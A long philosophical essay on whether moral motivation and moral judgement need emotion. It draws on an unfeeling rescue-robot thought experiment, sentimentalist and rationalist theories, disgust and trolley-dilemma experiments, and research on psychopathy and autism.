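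Some evidence suggests that wanting and feeling can occur separately. Chalmers cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes "wanting" from "liking". Rats that have lost the brain's dopamine reward system, which is usually involved in wanting, can still enjoy tastes. The robot would need the reverse, wanting without liking, but Chalmers reports that neuroscientists think each can occur without the other. He infers that a being with no capacity for affect could still have goals, such as helping those around it.

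The inference is not conclusive. A person who wants something without feeling anything now may want it only because she enjoyed it in the past. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* goes further and argues, on scientific grounds, that desires always consist partly of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes attached to the thought of a future event. If so, human beings may be unable to want anything without feeling. But engineers don't have to give a machine its goals the way evolution and experience gave us ours.

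A follower of Hume can therefore accept an agent that wants others to do well and feels nothing. It has a desire, because it is disposed to do whatever it believes will help them, and it has beliefs about how to help. Hume came close to this view when he described calm passions as "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". He probably would not have accepted an agent with no feeling, since he said that these passions produce little emotion, not that they produce none. Mogensen notes that two modern Humeans, Michael Smith and David Lewis, do not rely on felt desire, and that a third, Sinhababu, does but applies his theory only to human beings. So none of the three has to deny that an unfeeling machine could have a motive.

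Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios for no reason is still a problem for the view that an agent can be moved to act morally without feeling. A robot might prevent drownings in the same way, with no idea why drowning is bad. Smithies thinks the man's action is unintelligible because he lacks feelings, while Quinn thought it was because he lacked the belief that turning on radios would lead to something good. Mogensen argues that either a feeling or such a belief would be enough to make an action intelligible. If he is right, the robot does not need to feel anything about a drowning child, but it does need to judge that the child's death would be bad.

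Humeans explain action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, which leaves no obvious place for a judgement about what is good. Mogensen suggests that one mental state could be both the judgement and the desire. He thinks this is compatible with most of what Humeans believe, though not with the strictest separation of beliefs from desires.

### The amoralist

If the robot judges that it ought to save the child, the judgement itself may move it to act. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (Bromwich 2013). Most internalists add that the motivation can be weak, and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Externalists think that moral judgements often motivate people, but only because people also have something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be good.

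Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing out that people's motives closely follow their moral opinions. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic, until Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can say her new judgement changed her motives. Smith thinks externalists have to credit her with a general desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care only about that, because good people care directly about justice and about the people they love.

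Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, replies that a good person can care both about being moral and about the people she helps. The desire to be moral may lead someone who thinks she ought to help to want to help, and the new desire can then last without the first. This happens fairly often, as when a woman starts visiting a lonely neighbour because she thinks she should and ends up going because she is fond of him.

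The test case is the amoralist, who sincerely judges that something is wrong and does not care at all. If such a person is possible, simple internalism is false. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist does not mean what he says. For example, an unrepentant criminal may tell a judge that what he did was "wrong", but he is only repeating what other people call it because he hopes for a shorter sentence.

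That answer does not fit everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral motivation describes a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, yet still judges that she ought to. She is not depressed, confused or lying. An internalist might suspect that she thinks further work would be admirable rather than required, but insisting on this seems stubborn if she denies it. Some philosophers also offer psychopaths and people with certain brain injuries as real amoralists, though others doubt that they make genuine moral judgements.

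Cases like the aid worker's have led some internalists to weaken their view. On one version, a moral judgement need not motivate a person now, as long as related judgements did so in the past. On another, it is enough that beliefs with the same content motivate others in the person's community. A robot with no goals might then make moral judgements, provided that beliefs with the same content motivated the people around it. This second version keeps little of the idea that a judgement motivates whoever makes it.

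In a modern relative of Hume's argument, internalism and the Humean claim that beliefs never motivate by themselves together imply that moral judgements are not beliefs. Philosophers who think moral judgements are beliefs can reject internalism, as Peter Railton does, or the Humean claim, as John McDowell does. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both. Michael Smith tries to keep both. He treats a moral judgement as a belief about what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and argues that a rational person with such a belief would also want to act accordingly.

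Internalism requires moral judgements to motivate whoever makes them, but it doesn't require feeling. The amoralist may have strong feelings about many things and still not be moved by his moral judgements. An unfeeling robot that acts on its moral judgements has the motivation he lacks.

### A robot that wants to prevent harm

Suppose the rescue robot has the goal of preventing harm but has no feelings. It predicts who will get hurt, does whatever it expects to prevent this, and changes course when the current shifts. Someone who denies that it is morally moved might argue that only a desire can move an agent, that a desire has to be felt, and that the robot therefore has no motive.

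A Humean who wants to call the robot morally moved must deny that desires have to be felt, as most theorists of desire already do. A Kantian could deny that moral action has to begin from a desire, but would have to show that the robot recognises a moral law and acts because of it. Anyone who refuses to call the robot morally moved because it feels nothing must reject both arguments. They must also deny that Chalmers's Vulcans are morally moved, even though the Vulcans may spend their lives helping others.

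Kant would probably admit that the goal moves the robot but deny that it is a moral motive. Engineers gave the robot its goal much as nature gave the kind man his sympathy, and the goal leads to the right action only when preventing harm happens to be right. To answer him, a Humean must deny that duty is the only moral motive, as Hume did. Hume counted benevolence and kindness to children among the "instincts originally implanted in our natures". If a mother's kindness can be a moral motive although she did not choose it, the fact that engineers chose the robot's goal does not obviously disqualify it.

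An internalist will also ask whether the robot's motives follow its moral judgements. Suppose an old man on a roof, sane and well informed, refuses to leave his house. The robot judges that it would be wrong to drag him into the boat. If preventing harm is its only goal, it will drag him in anyway, and the judgement will have made no difference. If the robot was really making a moral judgement, it would be an amoralist in this one matter.

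The robot's builders could replace its goal with that of doing whatever it judges to be right. The robot would then leave the old man alone. But Michael Smith calls this single-minded concern with rightness a fetish, and it is only as safe as the robot's judgement. If the robot ever concluded that children do not matter, it would leave the child as well.

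## Whether a moral judgement is partly made of emotion

If a robot leaves the old man on his roof because it judges that dragging him off would be wrong, it is making a moral judgement. Some sentimentalists think a robot without feelings could not do this, because they hold that emotion is part of moral judgement itself.

The emotions in question are easier to identify in a case where nobody suffers. Suppose a dying man asks his daughter to burn his diaries unread, and she promises to. After the funeral she reads them all, enjoys them and tells nobody. If the dead feel nothing, she has hurt no one, but most people would still say she did wrong.

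### Anger without empathy

Prinz calls himself a "good old-fashioned sentimentalist". He thinks that to believe an act is wrong is to feel disapproval of it, and that disapproval is always some emotion of blame. He uses surveys by Paul Rozin and colleagues to match these emotions to kinds of wrong. People feel anger when someone harms others or violates their rights, disgust at what they see as polluting the body, and contempt for crimes against the community. Someone who hears about the diaries may feel angry at the daughter, and on this view the anger is the judgement that she did wrong.

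Empathy could not be part of this judgement, because the father feels nothing and the only feeling left to share is the daughter's enjoyment. Prinz gives similar examples, such as a pickpocket's victim who never notices the theft.

Even when a victim does suffer, an onlooker's feelings differ from the victim's. A robbery may leave the victim feeling vulnerable and despairing, but an onlooker feels angry with the robber. If the victim is angry too, the onlooker could catch that anger. But Prinz points out that the victim's anger is already a form of disapproval, so empathy would only pass on a judgement that the victim had made without empathy. Similarly, when one person helps another, the recipient feels grateful and the helper may feel pity, while an approving onlooker feels admiration.

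The philosopher Michael Slote defends the role of empathy by directing it at the person who acts. On his view, we approve of a kind act by catching the warmth behind it, and we disapprove of an act when we feel at odds with its motives. This explains the diaries case better, since the daughter was cold towards her father's wishes. Prinz replies that we can fail to share someone's motives without blaming them, just as we can fail to share their tastes without blaming them. People can also condemn someone whose motives they share. For example, a recovering paedophile may empathise with another paedophile and still condemn his actions harshly.

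A follower of Adam Smith could answer that we sympathise with the dead father by imagining ourselves in his place, as we do when we pity other dead people. But someone who reminds herself that he feels nothing can stop pitying him and still think that the daughter did wrong.

Whether or not empathy is part of a moral judgement, Prinz thinks people often judge without empathising first, because they learn to react directly to kinds of action. For example, they disapprove once they classify something as tax evasion, and it would be hard to say whose suffering they should have pictured first. People whose wallets are stolen can also judge that the theft was wrong, and it makes little sense to say that they empathise with themselves. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, defends empathy against this kind of criticism, arguing that it probably makes an important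 difference to moral judgement because emotions at least influence moral beliefs. That could be true even if many judgements need no empathy.

Sympathy in the sense of concern is harder to exclude. People can be concerned even for a beautiful building in disrepair, as Prinz (2013) observes in *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality*, so they could also be concerned for the dead man's wishes. Prinz leaves open whether morality needs concern, but he doubts that disapproval depends on it. We often become concerned for people because we already think that someone has wronged them, and we can be concerned for the victims of a natural disaster without blaming anybody.

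*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality* (2019) objects that moral competence involves more than making judgements. It describes a robot that has learned moral principles and acts on them, but treats them as just another program. On this view, a morally competent being would also feel bound by what others demand of it and care about more than itself. This may be a good reason to want empathy in a moral agent, but it is no reason to think that moral judgement requires it. The paper even assumes that the robot makes moral judgements, which Prinz would deny because the robot cannot feel anger either.

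### Judging calmly

People often make moral judgements while feeling little. A magistrate hearing his fortieth fare-dodging case of the day may feel only tired and still judge that the defendant acted wrongly. He could not do so if judging an act wrong consisted in feeling anger or contempt.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer has a version that avoids this. Eggers (2022) explains in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* that Sauer requires only a disposition to feel approval or disapproval. It must also cause the judgement in a way that the person could endorse on reflection, if fully informed and rational. The magistrate qualifies if he would have been indignant at nine in the morning and would stand by his indignation. Sauer adds the requirement about reflection to distinguish moral judgements from mere likes and dislikes, and calls the emotions that meet it "educated intuitions".

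The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives feeling a less direct role. By the age of three or four, children think it is wrong to hit someone even if the teacher allows it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the teacher says so. To explain this distinction, Nichols argues that people treat a rule as moral rather than conventional when it forbids something that upsets them anyway. Most people have an aversion to others' suffering, which supports a rule against hitting but not one about pyjamas. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on sentimentalism notes, applying such a rule to a particular case need not involve any feeling at the time. Nichols also thinks that rules which fit people's emotions are more likely to survive as cultures change, so much of feeling's influence on a person's moral judgements may come through the rules they inherit.

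The diaries are a slight problem for Nichols, because reading them caused no suffering that anyone could be averse to. He could reply that betrayal upsets people in general, and that the rule against breaking promises covers the dead as well as the living.

Other philosophers think that a moral judgement is about emotions but need not contain any. For Allan Gibbard, thinking that the daughter did wrong means thinking that it would be rational for her to feel guilty and for others to resent her, unless she has an excuse. Sedgwick's *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation* describes a similar view, on which judging an act wrong is equivalent to believing that guilt would be a fitting response. A person can think this calmly, just as someone too miserable to laugh can still recognise that a film is funny.

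Gibbard thinks that calling guilt rational means accepting norms that permit it, and that accepting a norm is a state of mind that tends to guide what people do and feel, not an ordinary belief. Others treat such a judgement as a belief about which emotions are appropriate. Eggers, who favours a related view, classifies these belief theories as rationalist, because the eighteenth-century dispute was about what moral judgements consist of, and beliefs about emotions are still beliefs.

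Nichols complains in *Sentimentalism naturalized* that recent sentimentalist accounts are far too complex to describe everyday moral judgement. A three-year-old who thinks that hitting is wrong presumably has no opinion about when guilt is fitting. These accounts also risk being circular. If we ask why the daughter ought to feel guilty, the natural answer is that she did something wrong, which is the thought the theory was meant to explain.

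Suppose the daughter's brother finds out years later and calmly thinks that she shouldn't have read the diaries. If a moral judgement has to be a feeling, he has not made one yet, or he feels more than he notices. For his thought to count as a moral judgement, Sauer requires only that he be disposed to disapprove, and Nichols requires that he apply a rule backed by feelings. On Gibbard's view, he has to accept that guilt would make sense for his sister, which he might do even if he had lost the capacity for anger. This leaves open whether he could accept it if he had never felt any emotion.

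### Experiments with disgust

Prinz and Sauer rely heavily on experiments. Eggers sets out their argument as follows:

1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgement.
2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgement.
3. If they are both, then moral judgements consist of emotions.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from studies of psychopaths and people with brain damage. Researchers have tested the second by changing people's emotions and looking for changes in their moral judgements.

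Anger is a poor choice for such experiments. May (2018) explains in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that someone who is angry about a stolen wallet also believes the thief had no justification, so it is hard to tell whether the feeling or the belief produced the judgement. Psychologists therefore often used disgust, which they induced in ways unrelated to the actions people were judging.

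In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read a certain word, then asked them to rate actions in short stories from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong). For a story about bribery, the average rating was 91.28 in the disgusted group and 78.73 in the control group. May points out that the participants were all highly hypnotisable, that disgust affected the ratings of only a minority of the stories in such experiments, and that both groups thought the bribery was wrong.

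Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) sat people at a dirty desk, exposed them to a foul smell, showed them a revolting film clip or had them recall a disgusting experience. They found harsher moral judgements mainly among people who were especially aware of their bodily feelings. Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz (2011) got a similar result with a bitter drink.

Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) then combined 51 published and unpublished experiments on disgust, with more than 5,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.11, a difference between the disgusted and control groups of about a ninth of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If you picked one person at random from each group, the disgusted one would be the harsher judge only about 53 times in 100. The unpublished experiments showed no effect, which suggests that experiments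 that found nothing had tended to go unpublished. In 2020 a group of laboratories led by Ghelfi repeated the experiment with the bitter drink, and Eggers cites their study as one that failed to confirm the earlier findings.

Angelika Seidel and Prinz tested music instead. Irritating noise made people judge violations of other people's autonomy more harshly, and uplifting classical music made them more willing to praise. May notes that these effects, too, were small and came from a single laboratory.

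Nichols (2002) tested his theory on table manners and found that people judged a disgusting breach of etiquette, such as spitting into a napkin at dinner, to be more serious than an ordinary breach and less dependent on what an authority allowed. Participants who were easily disgusted showed this pattern more strongly, although they were no more likely to call the act impermissible. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2009) could not reproduce the result with a much larger sample. They measured disgust sensitivity two weeks beforehand so that participants were less likely to guess the purpose of the study.

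Even large effects might not have given Prinz's view much support. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, argues that we can credit the participants with moral concepts only if they would withdraw a judgement once they learned that hypnotic disgust fully explained it. Someone who kept the judgement after learning this, with no other reason for it, would not seem to understand what "wrong" means.

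Haidt had another kind of evidence that emotion might be enough. He and his colleagues asked students about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex using two forms of contraception. About 80 per cent said it was wrong, and only 17 per cent withdrew this judgement after an interviewer answered each of their reasons. Some eventually said they just knew it was wrong, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

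But these students may have had reasons the interviewer failed to remove. Eggers quotes one who worried about pregnancy and, when the interviewer mentioned the contraception, replied that the safest sex is abstinence. This student may have thought even a tiny risk was too much. Others may have stuck to their answer out of embarrassment. The philosopher Peter Railton compares the siblings to people who play Russian roulette and survive, because the siblings risked serious psychological harm even if none came of it.

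### Scanning people who face dilemmas

Brain imaging seemed to offer more direct evidence of emotion in moral judgement. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people while they considered moral dilemmas, including two about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and most people find this permissible. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people find this wrong.

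Kauppinen (2022) reports in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality* that areas of the brain associated with emotion were active when people decided against pushing. In a later experiment, giving people an extra mental task slowed only those who decided to push. Greene concluded that people refuse to push because of an alarm-like reaction to violence at close quarters, and decide to push through slower reasoning about costs and benefits.

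Guy Kahane and colleagues (2012) found evidence that counterintuitive verdicts of any kind are associated with slow processing. For example, the few people who agree with Kant that one should not lie, even to a murderer looking for his victim, reach that verdict slowly, although they are refusing to calculate costs and benefits.

Greene's interpretation does not fit well with the claim that every moral judgement contains emotion. People who would push have also made a moral judgement, and on his account they made it largely by reasoning. He thinks their cost-benefit principles originate in milder feelings, which could help a sentimentalist, but a judgement based on those principles need not itself contain feeling.

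It is also hard to infer an emotion from a brain scan. May describes imaging as a coarse tool for identifying emotions and reports that finer measures found no strong correlation between automatic moral judgements and emotional experience. Even if a scan revealed an emotion, the emotion might have come after the judgement. In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar say the least controversial claim about how the two are related is that emotions follow from moral judgements, and rationalists can accept that claim.

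### From influence to ingredient

May thinks that people mistake fast reasoning for emotion. A parent may suddenly conclude that her son is on drugs, having put together a dozen small signs without noticing. Moral judgements can come about in the same way. People are much less likely to condemn a woman who poisons a colleague's coffee if she mistook the poison for sugar, and they judge harmful actions more severely than failures to prevent the same harm. May infers that they are rapidly applying principles about intention and action. This is his reply to Hume, who had warned that we can mistake a calm passion for reason. May allows that emotions help by drawing attention to relevant facts.

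These patterns are weaker evidence for rationalism than they look. Intentional poisoning also makes people angrier than accidental poisoning does, so a sentimentalist would predict the same answers. Kauppinen points out that May concedes a judgement can fit a principle even if the person did not reason from that principle.

In *Do emotions play an essential role in moral judgments*, McAuliffe (2019) reviewed research on disgust, anger, sympathy and guilt. He found that emotions and moral judgements often occur together, but found little evidence that emotions directly cause or constitute the judgements. People reliably felt emotions only when the conduct they were judging affected their own welfare or that of people they valued. If so, the magistrate is a typical case, and views that require a feeling every time face a serious objection. McAuliffe recommends that psychologists abandon sentimentalism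 and study how people think about harm and welfare. But the diaries are a problem for that proposal too, since the daughter did no obvious harm, so a rationalist needs some further principle, perhaps about keeping one's word.

Eggers argues that Prinz and Sauer's conclusion would not follow even if the experiments had gone better. Prinz and Sauer say that emotions are sufficient for moral judgement, but they mostly defend the weaker claim that emotions can alter it. Something can be necessary for a thing and alter it without being part of it. Bread needs heat, and more heat makes a darker loaf, but heat is not an ingredient. Similarly, fear can raise people's estimates of the chance of a plane crash, but those estimates are still beliefs.

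He also finds that the two halves of the argument concern different emotions. Researchers usually explain the moral failings of psychopaths by a lack of empathy or compassion, whereas the laboratory experiments manipulated disgust, anger and happiness. To connect the two, Prinz would have to say that moral judgements consist of empathic feelings that disgust and anger can alter, a view Prinz has rejected. Prinz would also have to explain why anger at a thief, disgust at incest and happiness at a good deed all count as the same kind of mental state, when disgust at mouldy cheese does not.

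Sauer's requirement about reflection causes its own difficulties. If a moral judgement is the emotion a person would have if fully informed and rational, real people never make one. If it is an emotion that survives later reflection, the brother cannot know on the train whether he has made a moral judgement or only had a passing reaction. Sauer could add that the brother must believe his disapproval will last, but Eggers then asks why that belief would not be enough by itself.

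### Feelings about the act itself

Sentimentalists can reply that the disgust experiments tested the wrong emotions. Their view concerns integral emotions, which are directed at the act itself, such as anger at someone for taking a bribe. Disgust at a bad smell has nothing to do with bribery, so a sensible person would discount it. Kauppinen therefore thinks that the weak effects of unrelated emotions count for little against sentimentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that May's evidence of rapid reasoning about intentions fits Hume's view that we use reason to establish the facts before we judge by feeling.

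This is a fair defence of sentimentalism, but it also removes much of the experimental support that Prinz claimed for it. Researchers turned to unrelated disgust because they could not separate integral emotions from the beliefs that accompany them. If only integral emotions are relevant, researchers need a clean way to test whether the anger or the belief accounts for the judgement, and nobody has yet found one. Kauppinen thinks there is still no consensus on how far affect shapes moral judgement, but he is confident that its influence is larger than many people used to believe.

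Prinz could also argue, as he sometimes does, that emotions are only parts of moral judgements. He could then explain how an emotion can both cause a judgement and be part of it, because disgust at a smell might contribute to disgust at the act. Eggers accepts that such an account is possible but sees no evidence that what changes is an emotion rather than a belief.

The brother on the train is still a problem for the view that emotion is only one of several components of moral judgement, because that view still requires him to feel something. A sentimentalist can reply that his feeling is too faint to notice, as Hume said of the calm passions. But unless there is independent evidence of that feeling, it is simpler to say that he has made a moral judgement without it.

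## What people with reduced empathy or emotion show

The brother on the train may feel nothing when he judges his sister, but he has presumably felt anger and guilt many times before, and his calm judgement may depend on those earlier feelings. Philosophers have therefore looked for people who have felt less since childhood or who lost some feeling later. They mostly discuss psychopathy, autism and damage to the front of the brain.

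A person is a counterexample to the claim that a feeling is necessary only if they lack that feeling and can still do what it is supposedly needed for. Both conditions are hard to establish. Someone who does not catch other people's feelings may still be concerned for them, and someone who gives a psychologist the right answers may only be repeating what other people say. If the claim is about how people learn morality, the person must also have lacked the feeling as a child. Failures are even harder to interpret, because someone who lacks empathy and reasons badly about morality may do so for another reason.

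### Psychopaths and school rules

Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. It covers emotional traits, such as a lack of empathy and remorse, and behaviour, such as impulsiveness and early crime. In *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, Bollard (2013) quotes Hare's remark that some psychopaths can torture people with about as much concern as we feel when carving a turkey. Most of the psychopaths researchers have studied are men in prison.

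If moral judgement requires empathy, psychopaths should have trouble telling what is wrong. Psychologists have checked this with the children's test behind Nichols's example of hitting and pyjamas, because everyone knows the expected answer to a direct question such as whether stabbing is wrong. As Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), they ask whether acts that hurt someone, such as pulling hair, and acts that merely break a rule, such as talking in class, would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them.

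In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The other patients drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths tended not to. Surprisingly, they were too strict, saying that breaking a convention would be wrong no matter who allowed it. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

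Blair gave one of the few precise accounts of how a lack of empathy could damage moral judgement. He thought that the sight of someone in distress normally makes a child stop what it is doing, and that children come to see acts that cause distress as wrong in themselves. A child who lacked this reaction would learn that both hitting and talking in class are forbidden, but could not tell that they are forbidden for different reasons. Prinz objects that this account cannot explain rules about acts that involve no violence. He also argues, according to *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality*, that children distinguish these two kinds of rule before they connect empathy with morality.

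The patients may also have been strict because they hoped to leave a secure hospital and thought it safest to condemn everything. Blair's defenders can answer that a patient who knew the difference would have made a better impression by answering correctly, but he might not have realised that the staff wanted him to call some offences acceptable.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 imprisoned offenders that the community regards only half of the acts on a list as moral violations, and asked them to identify those acts. This meant that offenders could not do well by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but intelligence did. Emotional deficits and antisocial behaviour were associated with somewhat worse performance. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence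 to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Under the new instructions, however, an offender who hears how the community classifies the acts can answer by predicting other people's opinions, much as the unrepentant criminal calls his crime "wrong" because others do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that psychopaths know which acts other people consider morally wrong, but weaker evidence that they consider those acts wrong themselves.

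The test may also be a poor measure of moral understanding in anyone. In an experiment by Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007), which May describes, most participants thought that using physical abuse to train soldiers was very bad, but only if government policy prohibited it. The philosopher Heidi Maibom gives the example of a meeting where only the person holding a stick may talk. Talking without the stick is rude, and many people would call it morally wrong, but it stops being wrong once the chair drops the rule. If ordinary people fail to distinguish moral from conventional rules this often, a psychopath who also fails to do so may not have misunderstood morality.

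### Dilemmas and questionnaires

Researchers have also given psychopathic people moral dilemmas like the footbridge case, and tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. A typical Kohlberg question is whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The score depends on which reasons people rank highly, not on whether they say yes. A principle such as the value of human life scores higher than fear of prison.

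*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies that used moral dilemmas or Kohlberg's tests, with 4,376 participants in 27 samples. The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for Kohlberg's tests, though the result for Kohlberg's tests could easily be due to chance. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so the overall figure may be too high.

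These numbers are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that psychopaths have no grasp of right and wrong. But only about one participant in ten was an offender or a psychiatric patient. Most were students or members of the public, and many of them had only filled in a questionnaire about their own personalities. Students who score as slightly callous are very different from the torturers Hare describes. The correlations behind the average also varied widely, from −0.41 in one sample to 0.67 in another.

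An unusual answer to a dilemma also may not be a moral failing. In the studies, willingness to kill one person to save several counted as the psychopathic answer, but a utilitarian would call it correct.

Marshall and colleagues separately analysed nine samples of people who had answered questionnaires about which considerations matter when deciding whether something is wrong. More psychopathic people gave less weight to whether someone was harmed (r = −0.26), and somewhat less to fairness, purity and authority. This fits the recognition claim better than the other results do, because someone could know that an act hurts people and still not treat the hurt as important. But the correlation is modest, and a person who reports caring less about harm still understands that it can count.

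A review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths (2020) also cast doubt on the idea that people who score highly on Hare's checklist have no conscience. Other researchers have examined whether psychopathic people make different judgements or just behave differently. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone in each dilemma, and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports a similar pattern in criminal offenders. Their overall psychopathy scores were unrelated to their moral decisions, although separate psychopathic traits were related to them in opposite directions.

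In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders answered moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know what is right but do not care. If so, psychopaths are real amoralists, and externalists are right that a person can make a moral judgement without being moved by it. An internalist can still say that psychopaths know only what others call wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports a relevant study of American online workers, which asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic people differ from others both in what they think society accepts and in their own standards, so Cima's conclusion is probably too simple.

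The usual dilemmas may also miss the problem. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) point out in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* that dilemmas about runaway trolleys test abstract principles, which people can apply without thinking about how anyone feels. When they asked separately about frightening people and physically hurting them, psychopathy affected judgements about causing fear much more than judgements about causing injury. Blair's theory predicts this result, which is better evidence that empathy plays a role than most of the dilemma studies provide. But the participants were members of the public, and misjudging how bad it is to frighten someone is a much narrower failing than being unable to make moral judgements.

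### What else psychopaths lack

Even if psychopaths judge badly, their lack of empathy may not be the reason. May retells Hare's story of a burglar who was surprised by an elderly householder. The old man would not stop screaming, so the burglar beat him into submission. The burglar then lay down to rest and was woken by the police.

The beating shows how little the burglar cared about the old man. But falling asleep at the scene was also terrible for the burglar himself, and he could have seen that without any sympathy for his victim. Psychopaths are often impulsive and easily distracted, have inflated opinions of themselves and learn poorly from punishment. May considers these failures of reason, which can impair a person's moral thinking as well as their plans for their own life. Morgan and Lilienfeld (2000) combined 39 studies with 4,589 participants and found that antisocial groups scored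 0.62 standard deviations worse than comparison groups on tests of executive functioning, the ability to plan and control what one does. The antisocial groups included people who were not psychopaths, so the figure may be different for psychopaths alone.

A defender of empathy can reply that some of these failures come from a lack of feeling. In *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, Aaltola (2014) argues that psychopaths' sometimes rigid use of words, which looks like an intellectual problem, may result from avoiding emotional words. She also cites research on people with normal cognitive abilities but severely impaired moral abilities. If she is right, rationalists cannot explain all of these failures by poor reasoning alone.

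Prinz suggests another explanation, which is that psychopaths may have weak moral emotions in general. Someone who rarely feels guilt would probably judge and behave badly even if he could share other people's pain. Psychopaths typically lack both guilt and empathy, so the evidence cannot easily show which matters more.

### Kennett's argument from autism

To separate empathy from the psychopath's other problems, researchers would need people who lacked empathy but were otherwise different. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thought that autistic people were such a group. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (Kennett 2002), she argued that their moral thinking supports Kant rather than Hume. As Bollard sets it out, the argument runs:

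1. Psychopaths are amoral, and a common explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy, but they are not amoral.
3. So a lack of empathy does not explain why psychopaths are amoral.
4. Autistic people have a "reverence for reason" that psychopaths lack, and this is what makes them moral agents.

Kennett meant autistic people without an intellectual disability. They may find it hard to work out what other people want, but she thought they could realise that other people's interests give them reasons "in the same way as one's own".

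Bollard illustrates her point with the case of Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old who disappeared while his family was spending the day in a town on the Mexican border. They searched frantically and eventually learned that he had walked ten miles back to their hotel. He had not told anyone because it had not occurred to him that they would worry. A psychopath might do the same while knowing how worried they would be. If someone explained the problem to both, only Jerry would probably treat the family's worry as a reason to leave a note next time.

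The argument works only if autistic people and psychopaths lack the same thing, and Bollard argues that they do not. Jerry had trouble with cognitive empathy, since he failed to work out what his family would feel. Psychopaths are often good at reading other people, which helps them manipulate others. They lack affective empathy, but there is considerable evidence that autistic people have it.

In one of the experiments that Bollard cites, Marian Sigman and colleagues had parents pretend to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice. But when the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded emotionally and tried to comfort the parent as often as the others did. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed adults photographs and asked what the person pictured was feeling. Autistic participants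 guessed wrong more often, but once they learned the right answer, their emotional reactions were as strong as the other participants'.

Aaltola also rejects the argument from autism and holds that affective empathy is the baseline of moral agency. Her later book, *Varieties of Empathy*, adds two layers. According to the Finnish review *Empatian lajeista ja niiden moraalisesta*, affective empathy forms the core of her model, reason and the other kinds of empathy surround it, and a reflective empathy that brings them all together forms the outer ring. On this view, Jerry is a moral agent because his family's distress can move him once he knows about it, while psychopaths are not moral agents because other people's distress cannot move them.

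Bollard and Aaltola have a strong case that autistic people are not examples of morality without affective empathy. It is harder to show that affective empathy makes autistic people moral, because they could have both affective empathy and Kennett's reverence for reason. The experiments with hammers and photographs cannot show which one leads someone to keep a promise or return a wallet. To find out, researchers would have to compare autistic people who differ in how much they share others' feelings and see whether their moral thinking differs too.

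Many autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying their own emotions. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them was in pain. In both groups, people with alexithymia tended to show a weaker response in a brain area involved in empathy. Other experiments suggest that autistic people rely less on their own emotions and more on rules when they judge whether behaviour is acceptable. If so, Kennett may have been partly right about how some autistic people reason, even if she was wrong about what they feel.

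### Misunderstanding in both directions

Autistic scholars have also criticised the idea that autistic people lack empathy. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure belongs to both. He called this the double empathy problem. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), by an autistic author, applies the philosophers' question to non-autistic people, who often fail to understand autistic people, yet nobody concludes that their moral agency is defective. The essay also describes the evidence for an empathy deficit as shaky and objects to philosophers who have used it to exclude autistic people from the moral community.

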